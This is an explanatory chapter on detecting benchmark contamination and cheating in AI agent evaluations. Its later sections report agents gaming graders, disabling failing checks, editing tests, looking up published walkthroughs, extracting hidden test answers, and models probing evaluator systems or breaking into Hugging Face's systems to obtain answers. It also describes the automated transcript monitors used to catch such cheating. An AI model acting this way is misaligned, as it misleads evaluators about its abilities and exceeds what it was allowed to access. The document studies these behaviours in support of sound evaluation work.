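Training contamination means that a model's training data contains test tasks, their answers, or close copies of either. (The next section covers a separate problem, agents that find answers during a run.) Anyone who has the training data can search it for test material, but most developers keep it private, so outsiders have to infer contamination from the model itself. If they can see the probability that the model gives each token, they can check whether it predicts the test's text suspiciously well. Otherwise, they can only give the model tasks and questions and study its answers.

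All of these methods make mistakes. A false alarm discredits an honest score, and a miss leaves an inflated one standing.

### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test's text. A program cuts each task into short overlapping runs of words and looks for the same runs in the training data. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. The developer can delete the matching documents before training, or report how many tasks matched.

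Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model was trained on the test. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, checked the top ten models on one leaderboard and found that none had disclosed its training data.

Searching a model's training data for text from a test produces false alarms when the test takes its text from a common source. SQuAD, a reading test, uses passages from Wikipedia, so a search finds matches for any model trained on Wikipedia, even if the training data includes none of the test's questions. SWE-bench has the same problem because its tasks contain code from popular projects that most models were trained on for legitimate reasons.

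A search for exact copies misses reworded tasks. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies still leaves paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, and examples distilled from other models. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this material remains in the published training data of Olmo 3. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that reword a test task or teach what is needed to solve it.

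The team converted every text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, picked the training examples closest to each test task, and had a language model judge which were real duplicates. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the later training data. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. Neither set tests agents. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

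The 76% figure for CodeForces is less certain than the MBPP figure. When the team checked the language model's judgments by hand, they found that the model had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. At that rate, a problem with no duplicates would almost certainly get at least one false match among 100 candidates, so the 76% depends on a second, stricter check that the team ran on the flagged pairs. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far more than such errors could produce.

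The same search also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark. The developers had run the usual filters and reported scores on ZebraLogic, and they fixed the error after learning of it. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence that the data was clean.

### Marker strings

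Some publishers put a long random string, often called a canary string, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then remove any document that contains the string from their training data. If they don't, a tester may be able to detect this by giving the model the start of the string and asking for the rest, or by checking whether the model gives the string a much higher probability than other random strings of the same length.

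A model is very unlikely to guess the string, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings of 32 hexadecimal digits. But a model that knows the string may have learned it from a web page that quotes it to explain the method, without having seen any of the tasks.

Misses are more common, since the method fails whenever someone copies a task into a blog post or a training set without its marker. Markers also came too late for SWE-bench, because its problem reports and fixes were on public websites before the benchmark existed. OpenAI recommends protecting new tests with passwords as well as filtering strictly by marker.

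### Token probabilities

A model usually gives higher probabilities to text it has trained on. A tester can therefore run a test task through the model, record the probability of each token given the text before it, and compare the result with a threshold. The average over all tokens is a poor guide, because most tokens in any text are easy to predict. A method called Min-K% uses only the hardest ones:

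Min-K% score = average of log p(token | preceding text) over the K% least likely tokens

For a task of 100 tokens and K = 20, the score is the average over the 20 tokens that the model found least likely. Unseen text should contain some tokens that are hard to predict, such as an odd name or number, which lower the score. If even the least likely tokens have fairly high probabilities, the model may have seen the text before.

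Fu and colleagues tested Min-K% and several similar methods on models whose training data is public, so they knew which passages each model had seen. For each dataset, they compared up to 1,000 passages that a model had seen in training with up to 1,000 unseen passages from the same source. They measured each method's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random seen passage above a random unseen one, which is 50% for guessing.

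On pretraining data, every method performed about as well as guessing. Min-K% scored between 48% and 54% on the datasets where the methods did worst and best overall. Models train on most pretraining text only once or twice, among trillions of tokens, and Fu and colleagues suspect that they learn general patterns instead of individual passages. Results varied widely on fine-tuning data, the smaller sets used later in training. Min-K% scored 93% on one medical dataset and near 50% on another.

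Predictable text causes false alarms, because a task full of stock phrases scores high on a contamination check whether or not the model has seen it in training. When Fu and colleagues took the seen and unseen passages from different subjects, the results depended mainly on which subject was easier to predict. An office task such as "Move my budget review to Thursday" would score high with almost any model.

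*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) tested five methods for detecting contamination on eight benchmarks, with models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. The methods agreed so weakly that they could not all have been right.

### The order of the tasks

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with a controlled rate of false alarms. It also needs token probabilities, but it compares the benchmark only with shuffled copies of itself. If the tasks are in random order and the model has never seen the file, the published order is no more likely than any other to get the highest probability. A model trained on the file may have learned which task follows which, and so give the published order a higher probability.

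To test the 200 office tasks, a researcher would join them into one long text in their published order and add up the log probabilities of all the tokens. The researcher would then shuffle the tasks many times and score each shuffled version in the same way:

p = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least as high) / (shuffles + 1)

If 4 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the published order, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A clean model would produce a value that low only once in 200 tests. With 999 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.001, so very strong evidence would take an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also offer a faster version, which divides the file into, say, 50 blocks, compares each block's published order with the average of its shuffles, and uses a t-test to check whether the 50 differences average more than zero.

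To see how much contamination the test could detect, the team trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks, inserting each benchmark between 1 and 100 times. The faster version of the test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in a billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In another experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

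The team then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. In about 30 comparisons, chance alone would produce a value that low about 3% of the time, and Oren and colleagues treat the result as borderline.

The guarantee against false alarms fails if the published order is not random. A file may number its questions or group similar ones, and a model will then assign a higher probability to the published order even if it never trained on the file. Oren and colleagues checked for this by running the test on models that could not have trained on the benchmark, including BioMedLM, which had trained only on medical papers, and GPT-2, which is older than the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The test falsely flagged at least one of the two on 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files.

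*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the ordering test to several open models with a strict threshold of 0.001, and all but one failed. One of the flagged benchmarks was XQUAD, which has several questions about each passage. If the published file keeps those questions together, a model that was never trained on the test could also fail, so the result needs the same kind of control before it counts as proof.

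The ordering test is less useful for agent benchmarks. It detects a model that trained on the whole file in order, but SWE-bench problems are more likely to enter training data as separate web pages. The test also can't detect training on the tasks if the developer shuffled them first.

### Contamination during reinforcement learning

All three kinds of probability test, including the one for marker strings, assume that training made the text more predictable to the model. This is true when a model is trained to predict text, but reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts at a task. A model could therefore practise a test task thousands of times without getting much better at predicting its wording.

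*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors did little better than guessing at contamination from reinforcement learning. It proposes a method called Self-Critique, which uses the fact that a model's answers become much less varied after reinforcement learning, and reports an AUC up to 30% higher than earlier methods. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detectors and found that signs of contamination from fine-tuning faded after later reinforcement learning, although the scores stayed inflated.

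These results weaken any finding that a modern agent was not trained on the test, because developers train agents heavily by reinforcement learning. The ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's data were also in the reinforcement learning stage, and the team found them only because the developers had published the data.

### Asking a model to recall a task

A tester with only a chat window can prompt the model for details of a test task. If the model reproduces details that the tester did not supply and that it could not have guessed, it must have seen the task or a text derived from it.

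OpenAI used this method on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real tasks with automatic grading. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required a new setting called "edit_only" in the web framework Django, which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting with this name in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

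In February 2026, OpenAI published the results of a wider search. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, official fix and tests, and had it question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could adapt to the replies. After each turn, another model rated how much new, task-specific detail had appeared. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, OpenAI had a model check the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples it published.

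All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only the number of a Django task, Gemini produced much of the description and the exact change to a pattern that checks usernames. Claude named the right file and function in the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix to Django's login code when given part of a sentence saying that the code should not query the database if the username is missing. Much of that fix could be guessed from the sentence, but the model's answer also included the fix's check for a missing password.

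OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model recalled. When it ran the same search on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar probe of SWE-bench Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Experts revealed each problem description to a model piece by piece and judged whether its replies contained details they had not yet revealed. For every model tested, the experts found evidence of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% the model recalled actual lines of the fix or details of the tests. The 18% figure is more convincing because the 65% figure also counts tasks where the model only named an affected file or function, which someone who knows the project might guess.

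In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tried to separate such guesses from memory. They gave ten models a problem report and the project's name, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, the best accuracy was 53% in the paper's summary and 56% in its chart.

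A fairer comparison leaves out reports that mention a file path or an import statement. On the rest, o3 scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified, 50% on mostly newer reports from the same 12 projects and 47% on the outside projects. Familiarity with the projects cannot easily explain the 20-point gap between old and newer reports. But the gap may have other causes, since engineers selected the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, and newer reports may concern files that did not exist when the model was trained. Liang and colleagues compared the number of files and the length of the reports for some of their benchmarks, but these are rough measures of difficulty.

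In another experiment, Liang and colleagues showed models the lines just before the place where a fix belongs and asked them to continue. o3-mini reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 11.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, the lowest share of any model tested, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%, the highest. Some of these matches may not be signs of memorization, since a section can be a single line that any competent programmer would write.

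A model that correctly describes a game's rules may have worked them out rather than remembered them. For *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 12 new games for testing agents, then showed a model screenshots of them and of games from three older benchmarks. The model recognised between 67% and 100% of the older games and none of the new ones, but it correctly described how half of the new games work. It could not have remembered them, so it must have worked out their rules from the screenshots. Asking for a game's name is therefore a better test of memory than asking for its rules.

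A model may have seen a task even if it fails to recall it. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which models reproduced text word for word only after seeing it repeatedly. A model may also refuse to quote its training data, or the tester may not find the right question.

If a model can recall material from the test, that proves it has seen the material, but not how much this raised its score. The model may remember the fix for a bug it could have fixed anyway, or know which file to change and still write a bad fix. OpenAI says that models that had seen the problems were more likely to succeed, but does not estimate how many points this added.

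Evaluators can sometimes roughly estimate how much contamination raised a score. Suppose the office agent scores 62% on its 200 public tasks, and its model can recall 40 of them. The agent passes 36 of those 40 and 88 of the other 160, which is 55%. If the recalled tasks were no easier than the rest, it would have passed about 22 of them without exposure, so contamination added about 14 passes, or 7 points. The true figure would be lower if the recalled tasks were easier, and higher if the model had also memorized tasks that the recall questions missed.

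### Comparing old tasks with fresh ones

A more direct way to measure score inflation is to give the agent new tasks of the same kind. GSM1k, the set of new school mathematics problems described earlier, was an influential example in 2024.

Suppose the office agent, which scored 62% on the 200 public tasks, scores 50% on 200 tasks that the company wrote after the model's training ended. For two independent sets of tasks:

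standard error of the gap = √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.50 × 0.50/200) ≈ 4.9 points

The gap is 12 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 22 points. If each set came from only 20 templates, with the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the standard error would be about 9.5 points, and chance could easily explain the gap.

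Even a gap that is clearly not due to chance may arise because the new tasks are harder, not because of contamination. Suppose an agent has seen neither set and passes 70% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If a fifth of the public tasks are hard, it scores 62% on them. If half of the new tasks are hard, it scores 50% on those, which gives the same 12-point gap without any contamination.

Recht and colleagues found that models scored lower on their new image tests, probably because the photographs were slightly harder. A model can also score lower on new tasks because they depend on recent events or software versions it has not learned about.

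A tester can estimate the difference in difficulty by giving both sets to people, or to a model that finished training before either set was public. Suppose an older agent that cannot have trained on either set scores 45% on the public tasks and 38% on the fresh ones. Its 7-point gap estimates the difference in difficulty, and subtracting that from the newer agent's 12-point gap leaves 5 points. But if all the errors are independent, the standard error of that remainder is about 7 points, so the tester can no longer say with any confidence that contamination raised the score. The correction also assumes that harder tasks lower both agents' scores by the same number of points, which may be wrong if one agent is much more capable.

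This method can also miss contamination. If the fresh tasks are easier than the public ones, they hide the inflation in the public score. If they are too similar to the public ones, an agent trained on that type of task will do equally well on both.

### Changing the wording or the code

A tester can change how the old tasks look instead of writing new ones. The underlying problems stay the same, so a drop in the score is less likely to come from a difference in difficulty.

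Chen and colleagues did this with SWE-bench Verified, changing each task in four ways. They reworded the problem description, renamed the project's files, functions and classes (a Django class called "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), rearranged the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. A program translated the agent's commands and its final fix back to the original names, so the usual tests could still grade the result. The agents worked in the same simple harness throughout.

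| Model | Original tasks | Reworded description | New names | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Rewording the problem descriptions made little difference to the scores, so a tester who had done only that would have seen almost no drop. New names alone lowered the scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and all four changes together lowered them by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, but its result is not comparable because it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure.

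The agents also took more actions. On one Django task, an agent found the same fix both times but needed 217 actions instead of 37, because it could no longer go straight to a familiar file. The two models that the team analysed used more than 80% of their additional actions to explore the code.

To check whether the changes simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied them to 110 problems from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.27% with and without the changes, which suggests that the changes did not add difficulty. This evidence is limited, though, because the set is small. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes on the old tasks, and a quarter of its 19 passes on the new ones would be only four or five, too few to distinguish reliably from chance.

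The lower scores also do not show that the models remembered particular tasks, because new names remove the benefit of general knowledge of Django, which many human programmers have too. A company that uses Django would want its agent to have that knowledge, but the lower score is probably more relevant to a company with its own private code.

### Memorised instances and learned generators

When a program generates the tasks, an agent can become familiar with them at several levels. It may have memorised the answers to particular instances, such as the budget review in task 4127 moving to 14:15. It may have learned a template, and so can handle any request to move a meeting to the first free time. Or it may have picked up habits that work on every task the generator produces. If the correct meeting time is always the earliest free one and the misfiled document is always the newest in its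 folder, an agent can learn to rely on both facts without reading the instructions closely.

The tester controls the generator and can therefore test each level separately. A new seed keeps the template but changes the people, dates and calendars. A new template adds a task the suite did not include, such as swapping the rooms of two meetings. New rules change what counts as correct for a familiar-looking request. For example, the office policy could be to prefer the latest free time instead of the earliest.

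| What the agent has learned | New seed | New template | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to particular instances | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls |
| Particular templates | Score holds | Score falls | Score falls |
| Habits that suit the generator | Score holds | Score holds | Score falls |
| The general skill | Score holds | Score holds | Score holds |

Real agents will usually show a mixture of these patterns, with scores that fall only partway. New seeds give the cleanest comparison because the same generator produces both sets, so any difference in difficulty is due to chance. The tester can also compare the results template by template. New templates can again differ in difficulty from the old ones because a person has to write them. For new rules, the tester can use the solver to confirm, for example, that finding the latest free time takes no more steps than finding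 the earliest.

Spiesberger and colleagues produced several of these patterns on purpose. They trained a version of Olmo 3 on half of the tasks in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. None of the benchmarks they used tested agents. On MuSR, a set of generated stories that require several steps of reasoning, accuracy rose from 66% to about 88% on the tasks in the training data and to 87% on the others. The model had learned how to handle this type of story, not just the answers, so a test with new seeds would not have revealed the training.

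When a model was trained on exact copies of half of MBPP's Python exercises, its accuracy rose by 16.6 points on that half and only 2.4 points on the other, as you would expect if it had memorised the answers. Training on reworded versions of the same exercises raised accuracy by 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively. The model also improved from 55% to 67% on HumanEval, a separate programming test, so the reworded exercises seem to have taught it something more general.

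To check whether the MuSR gains carried over to other problems, the team tested the model on a different set of detective puzzles. Its score did not improve, but it had started at 28%, close to the 24% or so expected from guessing, so the puzzles may have been too hard to reveal a gain. The training examples also included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the model may have benefited from imitating that reasoning.

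These experiments used artificial amounts of training data, so the team also tested a more realistic amount. It estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 examples in the real Olmo 3 data were duplicates of any given MBPP task. To match that rate, it trained three small models on 10,000 examples that included four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR tasks, which are half of the benchmark. On the other half, these models' accuracy was 10 to 11 points higher than that of models trained on clean data. However, the reworded tasks still made up 5% of the training examples, because the team duplicated all 125 tasks at once.

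*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested models on well-known school-level puzzles in Chinese, each with a small change to its conditions that altered the answer. Leading models often gave the original answer, and their performance fell by more than 50% in some cases. The models may have taken the changes for typos, which would be reasonable in ordinary use, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because adding instructions or worked examples to the prompt did not solve the problem.

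## How agents score without doing the task

An agent can pass a test without the ability the test is meant to measure, even if its model has never seen the test before. It may find the answer during the run, as Poolside's model did in the version history of its coding tasks, or it may submit something the grader accepts even though the work is not done.

### Answer lookup and grader gaming

In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the transcripts of its past agent tests for two problems. The first is answer lookup, which Hamin and Edelman, who describe the results, call "solution contamination". The agent reaches information that improperly reveals the solution. Unlike training contamination, this can happen on a test written after the model's training ended. They call the second problem "grader gaming", in which the agent exploits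 a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high score without fulfilling the purpose of the task.

The internet is a common source of answers. Cybench, for example, has 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions. The agent has to find a secret string, called a flag, by attacking a vulnerable program or studying its files, then submit it for an automated check. Competitors have posted walkthroughs of many of these puzzles, and CAISI found that GPT-5 and o3 sometimes used them. Agents can also find answers offline, as they did when someone mistakenly left a Cybench flag in a configuration file.

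Each CVE-Bench task asks the agent to attack a server through one known flaw in its software, and the grader checks for an effect such as the server becoming unresponsive. Some models took the server offline by overloading it, without using the flaw. Another example comes from SWE-bench Verified, where o4-mini was given a task about a check in the code that sometimes failed, and it disabled the check.

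CAISI counted such successes in 4.8% of its CVE-Bench runs. On SWE-bench Verified, it found answer lookup in 0.1% of runs and grader gaming in 0.2%. The cases were unevenly spread. o4-mini, one of five models tested, accounted for all five runs with grader gaming, which were 1% of its 498 tasks. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so closing a handful of loopholes would remove much of the problem.

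Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model that CAISI examined tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't affect their scores because the grader restores the original tests before scoring.

### Whose intent counts

NIST's CAISI argues that, for measurement, it matters whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, not whether the model knew it was breaking a rule.

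Suppose the generator in the office suite accidentally leaves a copy of the expected final state in the shared folder. An agent asked to move the budget review searches the folder for "budget", opens the file and books the time it gives, 14:15. Its pass doesn't show that it can compare five calendars, even though it broke no rule and a careful human assistant might have opened the same file. Another agent tries to alter the grader, fails, and then arranges the meeting properly. That agent earned its pass, but its attempt to tamper with the grader would give the company good reason not to use it.

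Whether an agent will knowingly break rules is therefore a separate question that matters to anyone deploying the agent. Some evaluators combine the two questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden. Under that definition, an agent may not be cheating if it looks up a walkthrough with a search tool that no rule forbids it to use. CAISI would count the lookup as cheating because the evaluator wanted to know whether the agent could solve the puzzle itself.

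What the evaluator intends to allow also has to match what the score is claimed to show. Programmers normally use a published fix if they find one, so a test of whether an agent can get bugs fixed by any legitimate means could allow lookup. But SWE-bench Verified is supposed to show how an agent handles a bug that nobody has fixed yet, when there would be no fix to look up.

### The HackDetect test

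A loophole affects a score only if an agent uses it and gets credit for the result. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by forcing every test to report a pass. This proved that the grader had a loophole, but it did not show that any published score relied on it.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure called HackDetect for identifying misleading scores. A language model answers three separate questions about each run: what the test exposed that should have been out of reach, whether the agent used it, and whether the resulting score was misleading. The model bases its answers on the task's rules, the transcript, the submitted work and the grader's output, and must cite specific records for each answer. HackDetect then checks the citations against the original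 records.

If the office agent opens the leaked file but still works out the time from the calendars, the score does not mislead, even though the test exposed an answer. An agent that copies the answer from the file gains nothing if the grader rejects the result for another reason. A score can also mislead when the agent had no strategy at all, as when an empty submission received full marks on WildClawBench, another agent test.

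Where a fair comparison exists, HackDetect also measures the size of the effect:

G = exploited score − intended score

G is the agent's score with the shortcut (the exploited score) minus its score on the same task without the shortcut (the intended score). If the office agent passes 75% of tasks with the leaked files in the folder and 60% after the company removes them, G is 0.15.

Shao and colleagues report five gaps in score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest, 1.00, comes from the empty submission. The smallest, 0.447, comes from Frontier Science, whose problems are taken from published papers. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the remaining runs averaged 0.403. All five gaps come from individual cases that happened to have a usable comparison, so they show how large the effect can be but not how large it usually is.

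One of the gaps is that an agent can exploit the way a task was generated. One program generated data for problems in which the solver has to work out which variables cause which others. It always listed causes before their effects, so a method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without that knowledge. In another case, the agent could see how a generator chose its random numbers, so it worked out the seed and made the best choice in every round. The researchers set up both cases to test whether HackDetect could explain them, so the cases don't show how often agents do this. They do show that agents can exploit deterministic generators in ways that a reviewer who reads only the submitted code may miss, because the agent never opens a forbidden file.

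The team also audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, it judged 67.0% of the 494 passing runs misleading, or about 34% of all 960 attempts at that benchmark. The judge probably missed some cases. On 53 hand-labelled runs, it caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from the source, and wrongly flagged two others.

Rates for the other benchmarks are hard to compare. The 21.7% for SWE-bench Verified, for instance, comes from runs the team picked because they looked suspicious. Most of the test suites with no misleading runs are internal to Tencent, where several of the researchers work. Private tests have fewer public answers to find, but an outside audit would be more convincing.

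### Three estimates for one benchmark

Published estimates of cheating on Cybench range from CAISI's 0.3% to 37.1% in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). The higher figure comes from running 22 models on Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty puzzles. In April 2026, after CAISI's estimate, an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs.

| Audit | Rate | Share of what | Models | What counted |
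|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, late 2025 | 0.3% | All runs | GPT-5 and earlier models | Successes that came from an online solution |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues, April 2026 | 3.4% (16 of 464) | Successful runs | Four models implicated | Successes from public walkthroughs or overwritten tests |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, July 2026 | 37.1% (78 of 210) | Successful runs | 22 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Successes in runs with any attempt to look up the solution or probe the test's files |

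The first figure has a different denominator from the other two. The 22 models that Kouremetis and colleagues tested made 506 attempts at the puzzles, and 78 of those attempts, or 15.4%, were cheated passes. This rate is the one to compare with CAISI's 0.3%, and it is still about 50 times higher.

Several differences between the studies could explain the rest. The 2026 study used newer models and gave them a ready-made web search tool, whereas CAISI's agents reached the web through general programming tools. Its main condition also gave the models no instructions about cheating, while other evaluators' instructions may have discouraged it. Finally, it counted a pass as cheating if the agent had searched for the puzzle by name, even if the search turned up nothing useful, but CAISI counted only successes that the cheating had produced. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes,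 so the figures are poor evidence that cheating became 50 times more common in eight months.

### Passes that the agent might have earned anyway

Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting a "solve rate", the share of tasks an agent passes with no sign of cheating. In their main condition, the average pass rate was 41.5% and the average solve rate was 26.1%. They attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating.

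This probably overstates how much cheating raised the scores. A solve rate treats every cheated pass as a failure, although the agent might have solved some of those puzzles honestly. The study's other two conditions test this by adding an instruction not to cheat. The solve rate rose to 36.0% with a plain instruction and was 34.4% with a stern one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. If these figures are closer to what the models can do without cheating, cheating accounted for about 5 to 7 points of the original 41.5%.

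Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles in the main condition, but only 8 of them cleanly, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated 2.4 times. When told not to cheat, it passed 20, all cleanly. It solved only 14 under the stern instruction, but each model attempted each puzzle once per condition, and the researchers estimate that chance alone can shift a model's result by about four puzzles. Eight models still cheated on at least one of the puzzles they passed under the stern instruction.

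Anthropic ran into the same problem on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Agents are supposed to search the web for this test, but using a page that contains the test's answers is still a shortcut. Anthropic connects the problem with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises BrowseComp can search for the test's answers instead of the fact in the question.

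After improving its detection, Anthropic flagged 11 answers by a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents as unintended solutions. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got 8 right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by nearly 0.9 points. Anthropic also flagged 11 answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still got 5 of those questions right in the rerun.

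Rerunning the agent without the shortcut is the fairest of these corrections because it measures the intended score directly. A rerun takes little work when an audit flags 11 questions, but a lot when the tasks take hours and a large share of the runs are suspect.

### Whether more capable models cheat more

AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend for more capable models to try more or less often. Kouremetis and colleagues likewise found no systematic relationship between a model's solve rate and how often it tried to cheat. AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter as much as its ability.

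However, NIST cites an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered coding tasks to make them impossible, so any pass had to come from cheating. This result and the cybersecurity one may both be right, because most of the cybersecurity puzzles can be solved, which gives a capable model less need to cheat.

Evaluators should count attempts to cheat separately from successes. In CAISI's Cybench transcripts, only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by finding a solution online, and GPT-5 did so more often. If two models try to cheat equally often, the more capable one may still gain more from it.

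It may also do more damage. One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

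### One model with three time horizons

In METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating was too common to correct for. METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks involve software and are graded automatically.

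METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In some runs, the model extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
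| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

So the same runs describe an agent that can handle a day and a half of skilled work, or nearly seven working weeks.

The estimates differ so much partly because of how a horizon turns passes into hours. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose b is 0.7, an invented value. An agent that passes 45% of 16-hour tasks then has a horizon of 12 hours. At a 75% pass rate, the horizon is 77 hours, and at 88% it is 275 hours. Between the first case and the last, the pass rate slightly less than doubles while the horizon grows 23-fold. When success declines slowly with task length, reclassifying a modest number of runs on long tasks can change the horizon by a large factor.

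Long tasks are also the scarcest. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and removed or changed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. Excluding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs still left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which explains why the upper limit of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

Each of the three treatments can bias the estimate of an agent's ability. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, suits claims about what the agent has shown it can do without cheating. It understates ability if the agent could have solved some of the tasks without the shortcut, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently could on Cybench. Counting cheating as success gives the agent as much credit for finding a loophole as for doing days of software work. Leaving the runs out assumes that they resemble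 the rest, but an agent may be more likely to cheat on tasks it finds hard, and removing those would make it look more capable than it is. Even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

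### Reading the transcripts

All of these corrections depend on finding the cheating first. A pass or fail score does not show it, so evaluators have to read the transcripts. They use language models for most of the reading because there are so many messages, about 168,000 in the Cybench study alone.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes one such system. Each reviewing model receives the transcript, the score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. It reports anything suspicious with a confidence rating from 1 to 10. The system averages the confidence ratings of several reviewers and keeps cases that average at least 5. People then confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported.

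Having people check the flagged runs matters most when cheating is rare. Suppose an automated reviewer catches 80% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, it flags 8 of them along with about 50 honest runs, so only about one flag in seven is correct. Counting every flag as cheating would give a rate of almost 6%, when the true rate is 1%. If 330 of the 1,000 runs involve cheating, nearly nine flags in ten are correct.

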